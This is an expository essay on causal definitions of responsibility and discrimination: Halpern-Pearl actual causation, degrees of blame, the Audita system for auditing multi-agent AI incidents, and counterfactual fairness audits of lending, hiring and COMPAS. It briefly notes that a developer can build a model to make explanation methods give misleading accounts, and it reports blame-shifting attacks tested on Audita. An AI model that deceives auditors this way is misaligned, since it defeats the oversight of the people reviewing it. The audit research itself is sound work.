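The probability of necessity, like the but-for wording in the EU's draft guidance, compares what happened with what would have happened without the flag. That comparison misleads when something else would have caused the same harm. Banks and hospitals create such cases whenever they run several models side by side.

Suppose the traveller's bank buys its fraud model from one company and a device check from another, and an alert from either freezes an account. Both products raise alerts while she is abroad. Her account would still have been frozen if either alert had been absent, so each company can truthfully claim that its product made no difference, and under the but-for test neither alert caused the freeze. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

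In a case of preemption, one cause produces the outcome before another can. Suppose the fraud model freezes her account at ten o'clock, and her rent is due at one. At noon the bank runs a rule that freezes any open account with heavy foreign spending, which would have frozen hers if it had still been open. The fraud model's alert again fails the but-for test because the rent payment would have been blocked anyway, even though the alert froze the account and the noon rule had no effect on it.

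Omissions cause the opposite problem. The bank's manual requires an analyst to review every freeze within an hour, and nobody reviews this one. If the analyst had reviewed it, she would have lifted the freeze, so her inaction passes the test. But so does the inaction of every other employee with the system access to lift it.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Computer scientists have tried to repair the but-for test with a definition of actual cause, meaning what caused a particular outcome in a particular case. The version that most recent work uses comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. It starts from a structural causal model and the actual values of its variables. X, which may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

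```
AC1   X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
AC2   There is a set W of other variables such that, with W held at its
      actual values w and X changed to some other value x′, the outcome
      does not occur:   [X ← x′, W ← w]  not-outcome
AC3   No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.
```

AC2 repairs the but-for test by letting the analyst hold some facts (the set W) as they were and then ask the but-for question. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 removes irrelevant additions to a cause, such as "the weather" in "the alert and the weather".

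Either of the two alerts was enough to freeze the account, so removing only one would not have kept it open, whatever else the analyst holds fixed at its actual value. Removing both would have kept it open. The two alerts together are therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause.

The preemption case needs variables for what each system did, as well as for what set it off:

```
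A  = 1                  the fraud model alerts
B  = 1                  her spending meets the noon rule's condition
FA = A                  the fraud model freezes the account
FB = B × (1 − FA)       the noon rule freezes it, if it is still open
frozen = max(FA, FB)
```

If the analyst holds FB at its actual value of 0 and sets A to 0, the account stays open, so the fraud model's alert is a cause. Setting B to 0 does not change the outcome, whatever else the analyst holds fixed, so meeting the noon rule's condition is not a cause. This matches what most people would say.

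The missed review is a cause with W empty. But the definition doesn't exclude the other employees as causes if the modeller gives each of them a variable.

Earlier versions of the definition let the analyst give W values it never had. That made each of two sufficient alerts a cause by itself, but it also produced strange results. In one example that Halpern discusses, a man loads a gun that nobody fires, and another man shoots the prisoner with a different gun. Under the original definition, loading the first gun is a cause of death. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and claims only that his is useful.

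### Degrees of responsibility

A joint verdict against two suppliers doesn't indicate how much either contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree to the original definition:

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote was decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the result was 11 to 0, five other people would have had to switch before any one vote was decisive, so the degree is 1/6. If there were two alerts and each was sufficient for the outcome, one would have had to be silent for the outcome to depend on the other, so each has degree 1/2.

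These degrees look like shares but are not, because each is calculated separately.

| Case | Degree of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two alerts, both needed for the freeze | 1 | 2 |
| Two alerts, either enough | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three alerts, any two enough | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| A vote of 11 to 0 | 1/6 | 1.83 |

A court could not use degrees of responsibility as percentages of the damages. It could divide each degree by the total, but then two alerts would get 50 per cent each whether both were needed or either was enough. Shapley values also split both cases equally. The undivided degrees are useful because they distinguish the two cases. Either supplier alone could have prevented the freeze if both alerts were needed, but not if one alert was enough.

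The degrees of responsibility can also add up to less than one. In Chockler and Halpern's version of the standard preemption example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's degree is 0. Suzy's is 1 if the analyst may imagine that Billy threw and missed. If that is too far-fetched because Billy never misses, the analyst has to imagine that he did not throw, and Suzy's degree drops to 1/2.

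### The lawyers' version

The legal scholar Richard Wright addressed these problems with the NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome. The fraud model's alert was enough on its own to freeze the account, so it was a necessary element of the set that contains only the alert. The same is true of the device check, so both are causes.

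*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) showed that a definition based on NESS agrees with the earlier Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that all of the latter's original examples meet. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proves a similar result for the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. In models where an extra alert can never prevent a freeze, something is part of an actual cause exactly when it passes the NESS test.

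The proof is easiest to follow with three alerts, any two of which are enough to cause the freeze. The smallest sufficient sets are the three possible pairs. Preventing the freeze requires breaking every pair, which takes the removal of two alerts. Every alert belongs to a sufficient pair and to some smallest group whose removal prevents the freeze. The NESS test shows only whether an alert contributed, while the degree of 1/2 also reflects how many alerts must be removed to prevent the freeze.

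Preemption needs the same care here. Her spending met the noon rule's condition, which looks sufficient for a freeze, so a lawyer who stops there will count the rule as a cause. The rule is excluded only if the sufficient set has to describe how the freeze came about. For the noon rule, that set would have to include the rule's own action, which never happened. Du and Chen reach agreement with the NESS test by removing preempted causes before applying either test.

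### The choice of variables

The main objection to all these definitions is that whoever draws the graph can change the verdict. Return to the two sufficient alerts, and suppose the modeller adds a variable D for "only the device check went off" and writes

```
frozen = max(A, D)
```

Both alerts went off, so D was 0. If the analyst holds D at 0 and removes the fraud model's alert, the account stays open. The fraud model is now the only cause, and the device check is not even part of one. Yet these equations predict a freeze in the same cases as the old ones. Halpern gives the same example using lightning and a dropped match, either of which could have started a forest fire. He considers this sensitivity to the choice of variables a strength, since a modeller who includes only a variable like D evidently cares only whether lightning was involved. That defence fails when the device check's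 supplier draws the graph, because the two suppliers disagree about what matters.

Under the older definitions, what counted as a cause also depended on the range of values a variable could take. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 120 kilograms were needed to kill them, both companies are causes. If 80 were enough, only A is a cause under the modified definition. Under the older ones, B is also a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms instead. Halpern observes that the law would typically count B as a contributor, and he is not sure what the right answer is.

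Equations also leave out what people regard as normal, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) notes that this is well known to affect which causes people name. One extension of the definition therefore considers an imagined situation only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. In the case of the missed review, only the analyst's omission counts as a cause, because checking the freeze would have been normal for the analyst but odd for an employee in the mortgage department.

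But "normal" can mean what people usually do or what they are supposed to do. If analysts at this bank skip nine reviews in ten, a review would have been the unusual event, and the usual practice would excuse the missed review. A reviewer should therefore take the standard from the manual or the law. The normality rule can also exclude too many causes. To show that the fraud model's alert preempted the noon rule, the analyst had to imagine that the noon rule did nothing to an open account that met its condition. That is less normal than what happened, so applying the normality rule strictly would stop the alert from being a cause by itself.

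Halpern answers the general objection by arguing that a richer model is often better, because some variable should record the fact that makes us call something a cause. In the preemption case, that fact is which system froze the account, and the bank's logs can confirm it. To apply Halpern's definition, one checks whether holding any set of facts fixed reveals a dependence, however strange the route. Urbaniak and colleagues answer the objection differently, by taking a weighted average over many such sets. The resulting score is higher for someone who drops a match beside a fuel pump than for someone whose match lands far away and sets fire to a squirrel, which runs to the pump. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when Halpern's definition is met. The analyst still has to choose the weights. Reviewers can't avoid such choices, but they can obtain a graph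 from each side and rely most on conclusions that hold in both.

### A supplier, a bank and an analyst

In most disputes over a flag, the parties did different kinds of things. Suppose an error in the supplier's model produces a false flag (E). The bank gives analysts only thirty seconds per case (T), and the analyst confirms the flag without opening the customer's file (N). A false flag survives if the analyst is rushed or does not open the file:

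```
wrongful freeze = E × max(T, N)
```

The supplier's error has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the freeze would not have happened without it. The bank's time limit and the analyst's failure to open the file get 1/2 each, since either was enough to let the error through. If the analyst had opened the file but run out of time to read it, the bank's degree would have been 1, so her carelessness lowers the bank's degree.

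The degrees of responsibility change if the analyst left the file closed because she had only thirty seconds. The graph then needs an arrow from the time limit (T) to the omission (N), because she would have opened the file without the limit. The bank's degree rises to 1 and the analyst's falls to 0. A reviewer can look for evidence of this link by checking whether she opens files when she has more time.

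*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects causation to what people were able to do. It proves that a group's choices caused an outcome, under the modified definition, exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided everyone else acted as the causal model predicts. In the paper's example, a driver is distracted, a detector notices an obstacle, and a driving assistant brakes. Switching off either the detector or the assistant would have led to a collision, so both caused the safe outcome. By the same reasoning, an analyst whose software has no button for lifting a freeze cannot have caused the freeze to continue.

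Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a framework for systems in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. (They call a referral a "flag", in a different sense from the one used here.) They measure the blameworthiness of introducing such a system by the increase in the probability of a wrong decision:

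```
δ = max( 0,  P(wrong | model and human) − P(wrong | human only) )
```

If analysts alone would get 4 per cent of cases wrong and the combined system gets 6 per cent wrong, δ is 0.02. Qi and colleagues then multiply δ by a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reflects the difference in cost, but they do not fix a formula for the factor. With a factor of 0.5, the result would be 0.01. Discounting for cost is reasonable for an organisation weighing its own options, but in a complaint it reduces the blame for a customer's loss because the bank saved money.

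For a single wrong decision, they first ask whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake.

| Would a person alone have been wrong too? | Did the model refer the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism |
| No | Either | The AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism |

Since software cannot pay damages, the AI's responsibility would in practice have to fall on its provider or deployer. The last row also fits poorly at a bank where analysts confirm every flag. Qi and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the model could have prevented the mistake by asking a person. But suppose the model did ask, and the analyst, who would have decided correctly on her own, deferred to its score. The framework then assigns her no responsibility, although her confirmation was a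 but-for cause of the freeze.

### What each party should have foreseen

The middle row of the table is also odd because the AI is responsible for not making a referral that would have changed nothing, since the person would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues defend this by judging the AI against what a responsible system should assume, which is that a person might help. They deliberately replace the real probabilities with the ones such a system should have used.

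Chockler and Halpern keep foresight separate from causation. They define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations the person considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner without knowing which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

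The analyst's degree of blame depends on which beliefs the reviewer uses to calculate it. Suppose she thinks that 5 per cent of the fraud model's flags are false. Confirming a false flag has responsibility 1 for a wrongful freeze, so her degree of blame is 0.05. If, according to complaint records she should have read, 40 per cent of the bank's flags on travelling customers are false, her degree of blame is 0.40. Chockler and Halpern give the similar example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. Her blame is zero given what she knew, but high given what she would have learned from the medical literature. Legal theories differ on whether to use what people knew, what they should have known, or what they learned afterwards.

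The same idea can help with the polluted river. If 80 kilograms were enough to kill the fish, and company B thought A was equally likely to dump 50 or 100, B's degree of blame is 1/2, even if A in fact dumped 100 and B was not a cause. Neither measure covers a person's intentions or alternatives, and Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgments must consider both.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

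Applying these definitions to a real incident requires a record of who did what. Du and Chen combine the definitions with such a record in Audita, a system for auditing accidents caused by AI agents, robots and human supervisors working together. Their paper is a preprint, and they designed the system more for factories and warehouses than for banks.

Every message in Audita names its author and contains an instruction, a list of the earlier messages that prompted it, and the effect the author intends. The author signs it, and a recorder seals batches of messages so that anybody can detect later changes. If the fraud model were one of the agents, it might send "freeze this account", cite the login record, and state that the account's status will change to "frozen". The causal analysis uses only certified messages, which are those that pass verification.

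An investigator then defines the harmful outcome, and Audita traces the citations backwards to find the messages that led to it. Before grading anything, it checks whether each message's intended effect really occurred and fed into the outcome. A command that never took effect, like that of the noon rule, drops out here. For the rest, Audita searches for actual causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and grades each one:

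```
ρ = 1 / ( |X| + |W| )
```

X is the group of messages that makes up the cause, and W is the set of facts held fixed. Two commands that were each sufficient for the outcome form one cause with nothing held fixed, so each gets 1/2. Each party receives the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. A missing message, such as a supervisor's order to halt, can also be a cause, but only if the supervisor had a registered duty to send it, so other employees who didn't send the order are not held responsible.

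Audita next replays the incident without the suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a chosen margin. If every component is deterministic, one replay is enough. Otherwise, Audita runs the incident many times with and without the suspected cause, and requires a larger fall to allow for chance. At 95 per cent confidence, Du and Chen's formula requires the observed fall to exceed the margin by about 0.30 with 100 runs of each version, or 0.09 with 1,000.

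The verdict has separate entries for duty, breach, causation and harm, so it can show, for instance, that a supplier broke a rule but that the breach made no difference. Du and Chen intend it as evidence for courts and insurers, who would still have to decide on liability.

### Results on simulated incidents

Du and Chen describe their quantitative evidence as simulated, and they have not tested Audita on physical robots or on systems in commercial use. One set of tests used real language models in an artificial task, in which a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked together on school mathematics problems and the researchers planted faults. The other set, CulpaBench, contains more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated factory, with patterns taken from 42 public records of robot accidents.

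The measure of error is the total difference between the grades that a method reported and the true ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Mathematics tasks | CulpaBench, average |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| A language model as judge | 0.589 | 0.303 |

A version of Audita that never saw the correct answers to the mathematics problems did slightly better, at 0.159. However, the "true" grades are degrees of responsibility limited to parties that broke a duty, which only Audita calculates. The table therefore partly measures whether a method uses Du and Chen's definition of responsibility. Without duties, Audita did no better on the mathematics tasks than removing one step at a time. Its lead over Shapley values on those tasks was also modest, and with the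 smallest of three language models, Shapley values were more accurate (0.041 against 0.111).

The results about single culprits depend less on that definition. In 138 of the 145 failures on the mathematics tasks, both a solver and the aggregator were causes, so a method that names one culprit would have missed the other. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita never blamed anyone, while the language-model judges blamed someone every time, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer. In another 74 cases, a robot struck a worker because nobody had sent the order to halt. Audita identified the omission, while the judges blamed an innocent party in at least two thirds of runs unless the prompt listed the party that had failed to send the order as a candidate.

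Audita loses its advantage when it cannot replay the incident. Who&When, an earlier benchmark, consists of 184 logs of failures that nobody can run again. A reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of them, against 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for three kinds of language-model judge. It identified the right step in 32.1 per cent, better than two of the three judges. Du and Chen claim only that the reduced version performs comparably to the judges.

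### Where Audita's guarantees stop

The guarantees rest on three assumptions: investigators can rerun every component exactly, the parties influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. Du and Chen tested what happens when some of these assumptions fail or someone attacks the record. Forged messages did not affect the verdict on the signed record, but on an unsigned copy they framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts. Deleted messages leave a trace, and Audita then reports a range for the grade. If someone deletes one of two sufficient commands, the other's grade becomes "between 1/2 and 1", because it may have been the only cause. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita did not assign it to anyone else.

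A dishonest insider with a valid key can try to shift blame to a colleague. He programs his agent to cause harm only when it receives a routine message from the colleague's agent, and to cite that message as the reason. The message is then a genuine but-for cause of the harm, with a grade of 1. This attack and a related one succeeded in all 600 trials, but Audita never found the victim culpable, because it requires both causation and a breach of the victim's own duties.

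That protection depends on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in about 70 per cent of cases. They also prove that a standard based only on the record cannot both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm, because people and models sometimes follow every rule and still get the answer wrong.

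The search is also slow, because its running time doubles with each additional candidate cause, from about one second for 8 candidates to a minute for 14. Audita also handles only harms that occur at a definite moment, such as a collision or a freeze, not ones that build up gradually, such as years of slightly worse loan offers.

Exact replay is the hardest assumption for a bank or hospital to meet, because one of the parties is the analyst who confirmed the flag. Her signed message would prove what she did, but not what she would have done without the flag.

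## Testing whether a protected characteristic caused the decision

An applicant who thinks a lender refused her because of her ethnicity is making a but-for claim, which is that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to another group. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) connects such claims to two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment means using a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, in the decision itself. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Such a practice may still be lawful if it is relevant enough to the business, a defence called business necessity.

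### Why a gap in approval rates does not show its cause

In admissions records from the University of California, Berkeley, the admission rates of men and women differed by 14 per cent in men's favour. Staff may have preferred men, women may have applied more often to departments that admitted few people, or both may have happened. Plečko and Bareinboim show that purely statistical measures cannot separate such mechanisms, even with unlimited data.

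Suppose a lender approves 64 per cent of applicants from the majority ethnic group and 42 per cent of those from a minority. Its decisions follow a rule that the reviewer cannot see:

```
chance of approval = 0.20 + 0.10G + 0.40C + 0.20A
```

G is 1 for majority applicants, C is 1 for applicants with a long credit history, and A is 1 for applicants over 40. Among majority applicants, 60 per cent have a long credit history and 50 per cent are over 40, compared with 40 per cent and 30 per cent of other applicants. Favouritism accounts for 10 points of the 22-point gap in approval rates. But a lender that ignored credit history and age and gave majority applicants a 22-point advantage could have the same two approval rates.

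Equal rates don't rule out an effect of the protected characteristic, either. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a firm hires accountants by a test score. Women do better than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are younger. The two effects are 14 points each and cancel out. Whether that is acceptable may depend on why the women left, which can't be learned from the hiring rates.

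### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the but-for question to each person. A model is counterfactually fair if its output would have had the same distribution had the person belonged to a different group:

```
P( Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X = x, A = a )  =  P( Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a )
```

Here, A is the protected characteristic, X the rest of the record, U the noise terms and Ŷ the model's output. Computing the right-hand side takes the three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

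One of their examples is an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. With invented numbers, let a driver's preference for red be X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A member with U = 2 has X = 3. If the insurer charges £100 × X, without using ethnicity, she pays £300. The insurer has treated her unfairly, because she would have paid £200 if she had not belonged to the group.

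A premium of £100 × (X − A) would be £200 in both cases, because X − A is her aggressiveness. This insurer therefore has to use ethnicity to be counterfactually fair, but the doctrine of disparate treatment forbids using it. A reviewer cannot tell whether a model is fair in this sense just by checking whether race is among its inputs.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected characteristic does not affect. Few records contain such variables. They studied data on 21,790 students from 163 US law schools and believed that race and sex influenced every recorded score. They therefore assumed that a hidden variable, "knowledge", also influenced the scores and was independent of race and sex. They estimated each student's knowledge and used it to predict first-year grades.

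| Model of first-year grades | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Noise terms of a simple additive model | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Making the predictions fair reduced their accuracy somewhat. The first two models' predictions changed when the student's race changed, though less when race was not an input. However, Kusner and colleagues used their own causal model to generate the altered student data, so this test could not reveal an error in that model. They accept that assumptions of this kind are generally impossible to refute, even with experiments on every variable.

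Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, whenever a characteristic acts through other variables, observational data and a complete causal graph cannot determine the individual effects on which counterfactual fairness depends. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 30 points above her group's average, and scores spread symmetrically around the average in both groups. In one causal model, she would also have been 30 points above that group's average had she belonged to the other group. In another, she would have been 30 points below it. Both models have the same graph and produce the same data. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes a general trade-off in which measures that distinguish more finely between people are more likely to need assumptions beyond the data.

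### Dividing a gap into three parts

Questions about groups are easier to answer. Write x0 for the minority and x1 for the majority, W for variables that group membership affects (here credit history), and Z for variables that differ between the groups without being effects of membership (here age). Plečko and Bareinboim divide the gap as follows, with the signs rearranged here so that the parts add up:

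```
direct    =  P( y[x1, W(x0)] | x0 )  −  P( y[x0] | x0 )
indirect  =  P( y[x1] | x0 )         −  P( y[x1, W(x0)] | x0 )
spurious  =  P( y[x1] | x1 )         −  P( y[x1] | x0 )
```

The term y[x1, W(x0)] is the decision a minority applicant would get if the lender treated her as a majority applicant but her credit history stayed as it was. The direct effect is the change in the decision due to that treatment alone. The indirect effect is the further change from giving her the credit history she would have had as a majority applicant. The spurious part is the remainder, which comes from differences, such as age, that group membership did not cause.

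If Z and W leave out no common causes, ordinary records determine all three:

```
direct    =  Σ [ P(y|x1,z,w) − P(y|x0,z,w) ] × P(w|x0,z) × P(z|x0)
indirect  =  Σ P(y|x1,z,w) × [ P(w|x1,z) − P(w|x0,z) ] × P(z|x0)
spurious  =  Σ P(y|x1,z) × [ P(z|x1) − P(z|x0) ]
```

If age and credit history are unrelated within each group, the lender's direct effect is 10 points. The indirect effect is 0.40 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 8 points, and the spurious part is 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.30), or 4 points.

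Averaging can still hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, and older men are 20 points less likely to be hired than older women. The direct effect of sex on hiring is zero across all applicants, but 3.6 points among the female applicants, who are younger on average. In another of their examples, a company disadvantages women by 9.2 points overall but treats the most highly educated women and men alike. The company argues that only highly educated applicants matter to it. The outcome of a discrimination case can therefore depend on which group of applicants is used to measure the effect.

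A reviewer should also check that the reported effects combine to give the observed gap. In census data on US government employees, men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. Plečko and Bareinboim report a direct effect of $9,980, an indirect effect of $5,126 and a spurious effect of −$1,675. Their formula adds the first two and subtracts the third, which gives $16,781. Reversing the sign of the spurious effect gives $13,431, much closer to the observed gap, so the published figure probably has the wrong sign.

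### What the COMPAS data show

Much of this research uses records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, to predict whether people would reoffend within two years. In the usual causal graph, race affects juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge, while age and sex are only correlated with race.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measured how predictions from these data change when a model is prevented from transmitting one of the three effects. Removing the indirect effect lowered the racial disparity by 5 per cent, and removing the spurious effect lowered it by 3 per cent. The direct effect played no significant part. Removing the indirect effect also reduced accuracy the most, by about 12 per cent on a standard measure, compared with 6 per cent for the spurious effect.

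*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) divides the spurious part further. It compares the outcome among white people in the data with the outcome if everyone's race had been set to white. The difference was −2.6 ± 0.4 percentage points, of which age accounted for −2.2 and sex for −0.4. The paper defines a spurious effect slightly differently, so these figures can't be added to the others.

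The negligible direct effect means race made little difference to predictions for people with the same age, sex and criminal record. The predictions may still be biased, because the criminal record may itself reflect race. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, attribute part of the higher recorded risk of Black defendants to heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, and argue that a causal model could adjust for it. That would require a good measure of policing and some way to correct the outcome, since police records show who was caught rather than who committed a crime.

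Plečko and Bareinboim also tried three established methods for closing the gap between racial groups in COMPAS predictions. All three reduced the gap substantially, but the direct, indirect and spurious effects did not necessarily disappear. Effects in opposite directions can offset one another, as they did for the accountants. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, for linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, the most accurate predictor with no gap almost never has all three effects at zero. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from equal rates after such a correction that race no longer affects an organisation's predictions.

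### Which paths are permissible

The three numbers do not determine how much of the lender's gap is wrongful. That depends on which reasons a court accepts.

| Reasons the court accepts | Part of the gap that counts against the lender |
|---|---|
| None | 22 points |
| Age | 18 points |
| Credit history | 14 points |
| Age and credit history | 10 points |

The data and the formulas are the same in every row. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) represents the choice of permissible causal paths as a list with a one or a zero for each path. Social consensus and the law usually determine this choice. If no path is permissible, the model must satisfy statistical parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions in both groups. If every path is permissible, it should satisfy predictive parity, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same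 actual outcome rate in both groups. No model can meet both standards when outcomes differ between the groups. In this framework, that conflict, which critics have treated as a paradox, is a disagreement about which paths to allow.

Plečko and Bareinboim propose that even when a path is permissible, the effect along it should be as large in the predictions as it is in reality. If differences in credit history account for 5 points of the true gap in repayment but 8 points of the predicted gap, the model relies on credit history too heavily, even if the law allows its use.

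An indirect effect can also combine reasons that a court would want to separate. Ganguly and colleagues use a graph of university admissions in which race can affect the outcome through choice of department, qualifications, hobbies and address. A court might accept qualifications as a reason but reject address. The analyst then needs a path-specific effect, which is the part of race's effect that travels along chosen arrows in the graph.

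Drawing the graph can involve part of the moral judgement. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a variable that race does not cause, so its contribution to a gap is spurious. In a policing example from Kusner and colleagues, segregated housing makes race a cause of where people live, so the contribution of location is indirect. If a court permits spurious differences but not indirect ones, the direction of one arrow could decide a city's case. I think the second graph is the better starting point wherever segregation has a documented history, because calling its effects "spurious" makes them sound like an accident of the data.

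### Causes missing from the records

These estimates assume that the records contain everything relevant. Suppose the lender's officers also looked at savings, which nobody recorded. If savings raise the chance of approval by b, and are more common by d among majority applicants of the same age and credit history, a simple additive model gives

```
estimated direct effect = true direct effect + b × d
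```

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. To explain away an estimate of 10 points, b × d must equal 0.10. For example, savings could raise the chance of approval by 40 points and be 25 points more common in the majority, or raise it by 20 points and be 50 points more common. Credit history, which serves as a benchmark, raises the chance of approval by 40 points and is 20 points more common in the majority. A hidden factor of equal strength would leave 2 of the 10 points unexplained, so the lender would need a stronger one to explain the whole estimate.

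If both sides agree that b × d lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the true direct effect is between 5 and 15 points. Reporting such a range is called partial identification. Plečko and Bareinboim mention it as a way to relax the assumption of no hidden common causes, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies it to counterfactual measures like these, including the effect of race on a recidivism score. For analysts who cannot agree on one causal model, Kusner and colleagues refer to a related method that requires predictions to be approximately fair under each competing model.

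If membership of the minority reduces people's savings, the 8 points moved out of the direct effect belong to the indirect effect, and the lender has to justify its use of savings. It also has to explain why its officers relied on a factor it failed to record.

### Changing the name on the file

An experiment avoids hidden common causes by randomly assigning the signal of group membership. The tester varies the name or another sign of race or sex in a set of files and keeps everything else the same. Researchers have long sent employers job applications with randomised names.

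Models are easier to test than employers because a tester can run the same file through a model under two different names without the first run affecting the second. Suppose a tester does this with 1,000 files. The decision changes in 50 of them, 40 in favour of the first name and 10 in favour of the second. On average, the first name raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. If the tester had instead given half the files one name and half the other, and the model had approved about half of all the files, the margin of error would have been about 6 points, too large to distinguish the effect from chance.

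Pairing also shows how many people the signal affected. The 3-point average does not show that 50 applicants' results depended on the name, or that 10 of them gained while the other 40 lost. A reviewer can apply the but-for test for the signal to a single applicant by running that applicant's file with the name changed.

In Karvonen and Marks's 2025 hiring experiments, clear bias appeared only when the prompts included realistic company details, and it favoured Black and female candidates. An audit therefore has to use the employer's own prompts and look for preferences in either direction.

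Testers also need many files, however many times they run each one. In the nursing-job question that Matton and colleagues put to GPT-3.5, swapping the genders raised the older candidate's chance of selection by 44 percentage points. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error is about 12 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the result covers only one pair of candidates, and more runs of the same question would not show how the model treats other pairs. If a model's answers vary between runs, the tester also has to run each version of each file more than once.

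Testers should compare scores as well as decisions. A name that lowers every score by 0.02 may not change any decisions in a small sample, but it can still affect applicants close to the threshold. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write that a model can reason unequally about different groups even when its decisions are equal. In their example, two loan applicants who differ only in their group are both approved, but in the explanation, debt counts more heavily against one and income counts more in favour of the other. They caution that explanation methods which only query a model cannot certify that its reasoning is fair, partly because a developer can design the model to make these methods produce misleading explanations.

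### What a swapped name misses

Randomising the name on an application identifies the effect of the name on the model's decision. Suppose the lender replaces its officers with a model that gives the same weight to credit history and age as they did, but no weight to ethnicity. The gap falls from 22 points to 12, and swapping names does not change the model's decisions. If past refusals by banks left minority customers with shorter credit histories, the model carries the effects of those refusals forward. The name test cannot detect these effects because it holds credit history fixed.

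A correction can also fail the test. The insurer's fair premium was £100 × (X − A), and the driver with A = 1 and X = 3 paid £200. A tester who changes A to 0 and leaves X at 3 gets £300, which looks like discrimination by ethnicity. Kusner and colleagues explain that this compares her with a different person, who likes red cars equally but drives more aggressively. Neither test resolves the legal question of whether the insurer's adjustment is unlawful treatment or a remedy for an unfair proxy.

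A name can also suggest social class or age, so testers should use several names and other signals for each group, and these should not all share the same unwanted association. Editing a model's internals, as Karvonen and Marks did, can provide further evidence about which information the model used.

### Whether race or sex can change while all else stays fixed

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the idea behind these methods. The effect of race with everything else held fixed only makes sense if race is separate from the other attributes, and they argue that those attributes partly constitute race. On this view, where a person lives, what schools were open to her and how others treat her are part of what being Black in the United States consists of, rather than effects of being Black.

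The liquidity ratio from the Bank of England's experiment illustrates the logical problem. Nobody can change the ratio while holding both the buffer and the outflows fixed, because the ratio consists of them. If race similarly consists of attributes such as neighbourhood, then y[x1, W(x0)], which describes a person of one race with the attributes she would have as a member of another, may not describe anything coherent, and more data would not help. Drawing a causal arrow from race to neighbourhood would then confuse a relationship of definition with one of cause and effect, as would drawing one from the buffer to the ratio.

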